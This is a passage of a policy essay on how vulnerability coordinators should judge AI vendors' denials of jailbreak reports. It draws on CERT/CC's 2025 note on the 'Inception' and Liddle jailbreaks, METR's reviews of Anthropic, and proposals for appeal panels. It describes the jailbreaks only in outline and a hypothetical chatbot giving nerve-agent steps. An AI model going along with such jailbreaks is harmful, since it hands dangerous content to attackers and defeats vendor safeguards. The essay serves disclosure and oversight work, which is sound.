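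The premise about ordinary software is also largely true. Idaho National Laboratory helps CISA coordinate disclosures. According to Bean (2026), *Vulnerability Disclosure handling*, its analysts ask the vendor to validate the researcher's claims, and turn to the laboratory's own testers, the Verification & Validation Lab, if they need a technical assessment. When the vendor has a patch, the analysts ask the researcher to check it where possible. The testers can check it instead if the researcher or the vendor won't cooperate. CERT/CC also looks at a report before it takes the case, "attempting to verify correctness of information", according to its *An Overview of the Coordination Process*.

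Coordinators usually trust the vendor while keeping the ability to check. A software vendor knows that if it falsely denies a flaw, a lab or researcher with a copy of the program could later prove it wrong. This gives the vendor a reason to be careful even if nobody runs the test. The vendor of a hosted model can change the model before anyone tests it, so coordinators have much less reason to trust its denial.

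The CVE programme may soon give AI companies more authority. At the end of March 2026, 502 approved organisations, called CVE Numbering Authorities, could assign identifiers themselves. In April, CISA's Lindsey Cerkovnik said that AI companies "should be better represented" in the programme, and an expert at the EU's cybersecurity agency said he would welcome them as numbering authorities, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Companies to Play Bigger Role in CVE Program, Says CISA* (2026). Both seem to have been thinking mostly of flaws that AI tools find in other people's software. But a company with authority over its own products would also decide first whether a flaw in its own model gets an identifier.

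Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes a 2026 investigation by METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models, into how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. The work took the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff for more than eleven weeks. That is roughly 28 weeks of one person's time, which no coordinator could spend on a typical report. But METR was studying the inside of a company, whereas running one prompt 59 times on a public chatbot costs about $13 and takes about two hours of reading. The work involved in independent testing is a good reason to rely on the vendor to explain what went wrong, but a poor reason to rely on it to say whether the chatbot gives the instructions.

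### Reasons for doubt

The argument against reliance also has three premises:

- The vendor gains from a negative finding.
- The vendor writes the policy that the flaw is supposed to break.
- Outsiders can't check the vendor's answer.

A denial saves a vendor the cost of a fix and some bad publicity. Defenders of vendors can reply that a false denial does the vendor more harm if someone exposes it, and that vendors do publish their own failures, as OpenAI did with the flattering version of GPT-4o and Anthropic did with its server bugs. In both cases, users had already noticed that something was wrong. People who report flaws also have an interest in the outcome, since a confirmed flaw can bring them money and credit.

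An interest in the result is therefore no reason to ignore what someone says, but it does affect how much the answer is worth. Suppose a coordinator gives a report a 50% chance of being true. If the flaw is real, the vendor admits it 70% of the time and denies it 30% of the time, either out of self-interest or because it tested too little. If there is no flaw, the vendor denies it 95% of the time and confirms it by mistake 5% of the time. Bayes' rule then gives:

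| Vendor's answer | Probability that the flaw is real |
|---|---|
| Admits the flaw | 93% |
| Denies it without details | 24% |

The percentages are invented, but the pattern holds whenever vendors are more likely to deny real flaws than to admit imaginary ones. A coordinator can usually treat an admission as confirmation. After a bare denial, the coordinator would have almost a one in four chance of closing a true report. If the vendor could show that the flaw did not appear in 59 trials under the reported conditions, and a real flaw would appear in 5% of trials, that chance would fall to about 5%.

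The reasoning for giving a vendor's admissions more weight than its denials also applies to reporters, so it isn't biased against vendors. A reporter who withdraws her own report has nothing to gain by it, so the coordinator should usually believe her.

The vendor's control over policy is a problem because the vendor can answer a report by declaring the behaviour acceptable or out of scope. Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee (2024), in *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI*, propose that vendors publish a card for each whole system, including its filters, stating the system's purpose and the problems the vendor doesn't intend to fix. In one of their examples, the vendor promises images that are "safe for work, safe for children, and free of demographic bias", and anyone could compare an output with that promise.

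A vendor can still protect itself by promising very little. Cattell and colleagues found the model card for one of Mistral's models too sparse for their process, but Meta's card for Llama 2 was extensive. A vendor that writes its policy in advance can't tailor it to an embarrassing report, though, particularly if the coordinator saves a copy on the day the report arrives. For the nerve agent instructions, the vendor's card hardly matters, because CERT/CC also counts unwritten policies.

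The most serious objection is that the vendor's answer is hard to check. Cattell and colleagues warn that a vendor could reject a valid report by claiming that the system's error rate is normal, a statistical claim that nobody else can verify. They are just as worried about reporters who choose their examples badly and make a sound system look faulty. A vendor can answer much of the objection about checking by releasing its prompts, counts, dates and outputs, so the objection is strongest when the vendor gives only a verdict.

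How far a coordinator should rely on the vendor therefore depends on the question:

| Question | Reasonable reliance on the vendor |
|---|---|
| Did the reported conversation take place? | Accept a yes. Before accepting a no, ask how long the vendor keeps its logs |
| Does the public product give the output? | Test it, and use the vendor's figures as a second measurement |
| Is the product unaffected? | Accept this only with the version, the prompts and the number of trials |
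| What caused the behaviour, and what has changed? | Rely on the vendor, and attribute the explanation to it |
| Does the fix work? | Test it again with wordings that the vendor hasn't seen |

### When an outsider read the private version

METR's work at Anthropic allowed a rare comparison of a company's public and private accounts of itself. In a risk report published in August 2026, Anthropic said that AI had sped up its research significantly, but by less than a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the central estimate in the unpublished version, which METR read, was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but considered a true figure above two plausible. METR calculated that one indicator in the private report implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more than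 "less than two".

In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk of a catastrophe from the company's models was low at the time, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

Anthropic's public sentence was consistent with its central estimate, but it left out how close that estimate was to the threshold and how unsure the company was. A vendor could similarly announce that a jailbreak "did not meet our 50% reproducibility threshold" after measuring 49 successes in 100 trials. A coordinator should therefore ask for the number of successes and trials behind any verdict.

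This is one report from one company, about the speed of research, so it doesn't show how often vendors misdescribe tests of their models' flaws. Anthropic also chose to give METR access, and a company with more to hide might not have. But METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) had also found a fault in Anthropic's earlier risk report, from February. It found that, even with the changes Anthropic was expected to make, the report's argument overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before it could fully automate it.

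### Two jailbreaks and eight AI services

When CERT/CC published *Various GPT services are vulnerable to two systemic jailbreaks* on 25 April 2025, some vendors had responded and others had not. Dave Kuszmar, who had also found Time Bandit, reported one of the jailbreaks, "Inception", which relies on an imaginary scenario. Jacob Liddle reported the other, which starts by asking the model how it should not answer a request. CERT/CC wrote that almost exactly the same wording worked on multiple models. It considered the jailbreaks low in severity on their own, but thought that such a widespread weakness raised the risk.

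In the text of the note, CERT/CC names eight services as affected by Inception, and all of them except Meta's as affected by Liddle's jailbreak. The list of vendors further down the page is quite different:

| Vendor | Affected, according to the text | Status for Inception | Status for Liddle's jailbreak | Date notified | Statement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Both | Not Affected | Unknown | 6 March | Yes |
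| Anthropic, Google, Mistral AI, OpenAI | Both | Unknown | Unknown | 6 March | None |
| Meta | Inception | Unknown | Unknown | 18 March | None |
| X (Grok) | Both | Unknown | Unknown | 8 April | None |
| Microsoft (Copilot) | Both | No entry | No entry | Not given | None |

DeepSeek is the only vendor that answered on the page, and its answer doesn't match its status. It said that the "internal parameters" and "system prompt" in the example it received were hallucinations, so the model had leaked no real information. That may well be true, but the note is about getting past a model's safeguards, not leaks. DeepSeek then described the behaviour as "a traditional jailbreak attack" rather than an "architectural-level vulnerability", and promised to keep improving the model's security. It appears to have accepted roughly what Kuszmar had reported while denying that this counted as a vulnerability.

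The statement deserves more weight than the label because it goes against DeepSeek's interest. It is some evidence that Inception worked on DeepSeek's model, but it isn't conclusive, because the company doesn't say that it ran the jailbreak itself. CERT/CC could have settled the matter by asking whether Inception had made the model produce forbidden content and how many times DeepSeek had tried the jailbreak.

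The label at least shows that CERT/CC didn't favour American companies over a Chinese one, since DeepSeek has the best status on the page. Publishing a vendor's objection is also normal practice, as CERT/CC's *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* commits it to posting authenticated statements from vendors that disagree with its assessment. This is fair to both sides, but here it leaves readers with two incompatible answers about the same product.

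Silence from the six vendors marked "Unknown" is not evidence either way. It means least for X, which had 17 days between notification and publication, while Meta had 38 and the other four had 50. Microsoft's absence is harder to interpret because the page doesn't show whether CERT/CC contacted the company.

CERT/CC also says that "various affected vendors have provided statements" and have changed their services to prevent the jailbreak. The page contains only one statement, from a vendor listed as "Not Affected", and it doesn't mention any specific change. Other vendors may have replied by email, but a Claude or Gemini customer can't tell from the page whether that service changed or whether anyone tested it afterwards.

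CERT/CC also does not describe any testing of its own. In its Time Bandit note three months earlier, it said its analysts had replicated the behaviour. In this note, it asserts that the jailbreaks work without saying who ran them, on which versions or how many times. Its analysts may have run them without recording it in the note, or they may have relied on the reporters' transcripts.

A reader can reasonably conclude from the note that two people reported related jailbreaks, that CERT/CC found the reports credible, and that the jailbreaks probably worked on at least some of the named services in early 2025. The note doesn't establish that any particular product was vulnerable on a particular date, how often the jailbreaks succeeded, or that any vendor fixed them.

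The machine-readable version of the note is more misleading. CERT/CC leaves vendors with an unknown status out of this format, as it did in the Time Bandit case, so six are missing. The file lists DeepSeek as not affected by Inception and lists no product for Liddle's jailbreak. A security team that imported the file would see only one vendor, marked as not affected, even though the note names eight services as vulnerable.

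A vendor's check can establish only what happens on its own product, which is a particular problem for widespread weaknesses like these. An earlier CERT/CC note describes an extreme case, in which attackers can use specially altered inputs to fool any classifier trained by gradient descent, the standard method for training neural networks. CERT/CC asked whom it should coordinate with, since the inventors of gradient descent could not repair other people's products. It concluded that the traditional model, in which the vendor is best placed to fix a problem, may not suit some flaws in AI.

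### Arrangements that need less trust

A coordinator doesn't have to choose between taking the vendor's word and doing everything itself.

The vendor can run a test that the coordinator designs. The coordinator specifies the prompts, the model version, the number of trials and the grading rule, and the vendor returns every output, including the failures. This takes little work for the coordinator, and the vendor can also run the test without its filters. But the vendor controls the machines, so it could test a version that it has already patched, and it sees the wording of every prompt.

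A spot check makes it harder for a vendor to misreport its results. Suppose the coordinator has 100 wordings. Before contacting the vendor, an analyst picks ten at random and runs each many times on the public product. She then sends the vendor all 100 without saying which ten she tried. If the vendor misreported the results for 20 of the 100, her ten would have about a 90% chance of including at least one of those. If her results differed from the vendor's, she would still have to find out whether the cause was dishonesty or a different configuration.

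**The coordinator tests a copy that the vendor has set aside.** When the report arrives, the vendor preserves the whole configuration, including the system prompt and filters, and gives the coordinator's analyst access to it. This is more useful than an ordinary snapshot, which may contain only the model. The analyst chooses the prompts and counts the results herself. Her main difficulty is confirming that the copy matches what the reporter used. She can compare its answers with those she collected from the public product on the first day, but this could miss a filter that affects only one subject. If the coordinator takes three weeks to find the right contact, the vendor may no longer have the old configuration.

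**A third-party laboratory runs the test.** This takes the work away from both the vendor and the coordinator, but the laboratory's independence depends on its agreement with the vendor. METR's reviews of Anthropic in autumn 2026 show how much the terms can vary:

- In September, METR (2026) summarised its evaluation of Claude Mythos 5.1, for which it took no payment. The evidence came mainly from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, a questionnaire and an interview. METR also ran a few tests of its own during ten business days of access. Anthropic could review and edit the summary before METR signed off on it.
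- In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, relied entirely on Anthropic's internal report. The company could have vetoed publication or redacted any part of the review. It made no redactions, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions.
- In November, METR had much more access, and the right to disclose whether redactions affected its findings. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that the evaluators had found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

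Anthropic said the redacted details could help other developers move faster. Sam McCandlish, one of its founders, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's outside evaluation of the company harder to check, and METR wrote that readers had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal", as Brinsa reports.

A jailbreak test should be easier to publish, because a result such as "14 successes in 60 trials" contains no information about how to build a better model. A coordinator that uses a laboratory should insist on the right to publish the counts, the version and a description of anything the vendor withheld. The coordinator should also disclose whether the laboratory depends on that vendor for future access, because even an unpaid evaluator may not want to lose it.

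**Several reporters repeat the test.** The coordinator could ask five people it trusts to run the prompt 20 times each from their own accounts and send back every transcript. If the jailbreak works 5% of the time on each account, the chance that all 100 trials fail is about 0.6%, compared with 36% for one person's 20 trials. Using several accounts also helps show whether the behaviour depends on the original reporter's account memory or location. However, five more people would know about the jailbreak during the embargo, which makes a leak more likely. The coordinator also has to recruit them before they know whether the jailbreak works for them, because counting only people who write in to say it worked would repeat the selection bias of the original report.

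**A panel decides disputed cases.** Cattell and colleagues argue that a vendor shouldn't have sole authority over whether a flaw exists, especially when nobody else can verify it. Their proposed system, Coordinated Flaw Disclosure, works like this:

1. The reporter submits one or more outputs and argues that they contradict the vendor's published card.
2. The vendor checks whether the outputs support the claim and whether the problem falls within the card's scope. It can reject the report, or ask for more data if the sample is too small or biased.
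3. The reporter can appeal against a rejection to an independent panel.
4. If the vendor says that the reporter's sample is unrepresentative, the panel can ask for the vendor's own data. The panel and the vendor decide together whether the data is too sensitive for the reporter to see.
5. If the data doesn't refute the report, the panel recognises the flaw, and the vendor is expected to start work on a fix.

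Cattell and colleagues also want the system to keep the examples from accepted reports and rerun them periodically, because a flaw can return in a later version. Appeals have precedents in the CVE programme and on bug bounty platforms such as HackerOne, which offers mediation. Cattell and colleagues admit that taking the final decision away from vendors would depart significantly from the way vendors issue CVE identifiers for their own products.

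The panel's access to confidential data only partly addresses the complaint that outsiders can't check the vendor. The vendor would still supply the data and could choose a flattering sample, just as a reporter could choose a damning one. The reporter might spot the problem but may not be allowed to see the data. The panel could reduce this risk by choosing the sample itself, for example by asking for every conversation about a given subject from a randomly chosen day.

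Workload could be another problem. Cattell and colleagues expect reporters and vendors to settle most cases between themselves, as they do for ordinary software. But at the DEF CON event that tested their ideas, the judges sent back most reports at the first stage, and they had complete logs. If even a modest share of rejected reporters appealed, a panel without such logs could quickly become overloaded. The panel would also need vendors to agree to take part, and a vendor that denies every report has little reason to agree.

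For a typical jailbreak report, the coordinator probably gets the best value by running a small test on the first day and designing a larger one for the vendor to run. Using a laboratory or panel makes more sense when the two results conflict or the possible harm is severe.

### Deciding whether to publish

When the embargo ends, the coordinator may still be unsure whether the reported flaw is real. CERT/CC doesn't publish every report it receives. It decides mainly based on the flaw's scope and severity and on whether its involvement would add value. It makes the final decision about what goes on its website, so a vendor's denial doesn't prevent publication.

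Decision theory offers a simple rule for these cases. Let *p* be the probability that the flaw is real, *C*₁ the cost of publishing a false advisory and *C*₂ the cost of withholding a true one. Publishing has an expected cost of (1 − *p*)*C*₁, and withholding has an expected cost of *p* *C*₂. Publishing is better when

*p* > *C*₁ / (*C*₁ + *C*₂)

A false advisory damages the vendor's reputation, wastes its customers' time and reduces trust in the coordinator. Withholding a true one mostly harms users and others, because nobody warned them.

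The report that the vendor denied without details still had a 24% chance of being true. If a false advisory would do 20 units of harm and withholding a true one would do 80, publishing does less expected harm whenever the chance that the report is true is above 20 / (20 + 80), or 20%. The coordinator should therefore publish, even though the report is probably false.

That conclusion depends on an assumption that often fails for jailbreaks, namely that publishing a true advisory does no harm. An advisory may help attackers, particularly if the vendor hasn't fixed the flaw. If *C*₃ is the cost of that help, and it is smaller than *C*₂, the threshold becomes

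*C*₁ / (*C*₁ + *C*₂ − *C*₃)

If *C*₃ is 30 units, the threshold in the example rises to about 29%, and the coordinator should hold back. If *C*₃ is as large as *C*₂, publishing is never better, however certain the coordinator is. The coordinator can reduce *C*₃ by leaving out the prompt and describing the technique only in general terms.

Nobody can measure these harms precisely, so the rule is better for locating disagreements than for settling them. Two analysts who disagree about publishing may find that they agree on the probability and differ only about the harm. The rule also explains why severity matters so much. Cattell and colleagues describe a range from incidents that must not happen even once to errors that matter only when there are billions of them. Nerve agent instructions are at the severe end, where *C*₂ is very high and weak evidence may justify a warning, while a spam filter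 missing one message is at the other end.

Besides publishing or staying silent, the coordinator can wait a week and run more trials, which is worthwhile if the result could move *p* across the threshold and the delay is unlikely to hurt anyone. It can also warn a smaller group. Before publishing, CERT/CC can share information with outside experts, its sponsors and critical infrastructure operators it believes are at risk.

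### What an advisory could say

Precise wording reduces the harm of a mistaken advisory, *C*₁, which lets a coordinator publish on weaker evidence. For example, "A reporter supplied a transcript, which we have not been able to reproduce in 60 trials" remains true whatever the explanation, whereas "The vendor's chatbot is vulnerable" is wrong if the reporter faked her transcript.

An advisory should say who tested what, when and how often, and should keep the vendor's claims separate from the coordinator's results. The wording below is a suggestion for the nerve agent chatbot, with invented figures, and not a format that CERT/CC uses:

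> A reporter told us that on 14 November 2026 they obtained weapons instructions from the chatbot in 12 of 40 new conversations, after 25 other wordings had failed. On 18 November, we ran the reported prompt in 60 new conversations on the vendor's website, using a paid account with memory and search off. The chatbot gave at least one specific production step in 14 of them (23%, 95% confidence interval 14% to 35%). Two people read every answer, and a chemist judged three of the answers to be dangerous. The vendor says that it added a filter on 24 November, but it has not told us how it tested the filter. When we retested on 2 December, the reported prompt failed in all 60 new conversations. We also tried 70 other wordings twice each, and the chatbot gave weapons instructions in 9 of 140 conversations, compared with 21 of 140 before the filter. We did not test the vendor's programming interface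 or other companies' products that use the same model.

This advisory shows that the filter helped but didn't remove the weakness. The vendor can dispute a specific number instead of the whole finding, and another analyst could repeat the test if she obtained the prompts privately.

The status field also needs to change, since many readers and all automated tools rely on it. Each vendor's entry could record the coordinator's result and the vendor's position separately instead of giving a single label. In the 2025 note, DeepSeek's entry for Inception might then have read "coordinator: no test described; vendor: accepts that this is a jailbreak, denies a vulnerability". Entries for vendors that did not respond would have said "no test described" and "no reply", and Microsoft would have needed a different entry.
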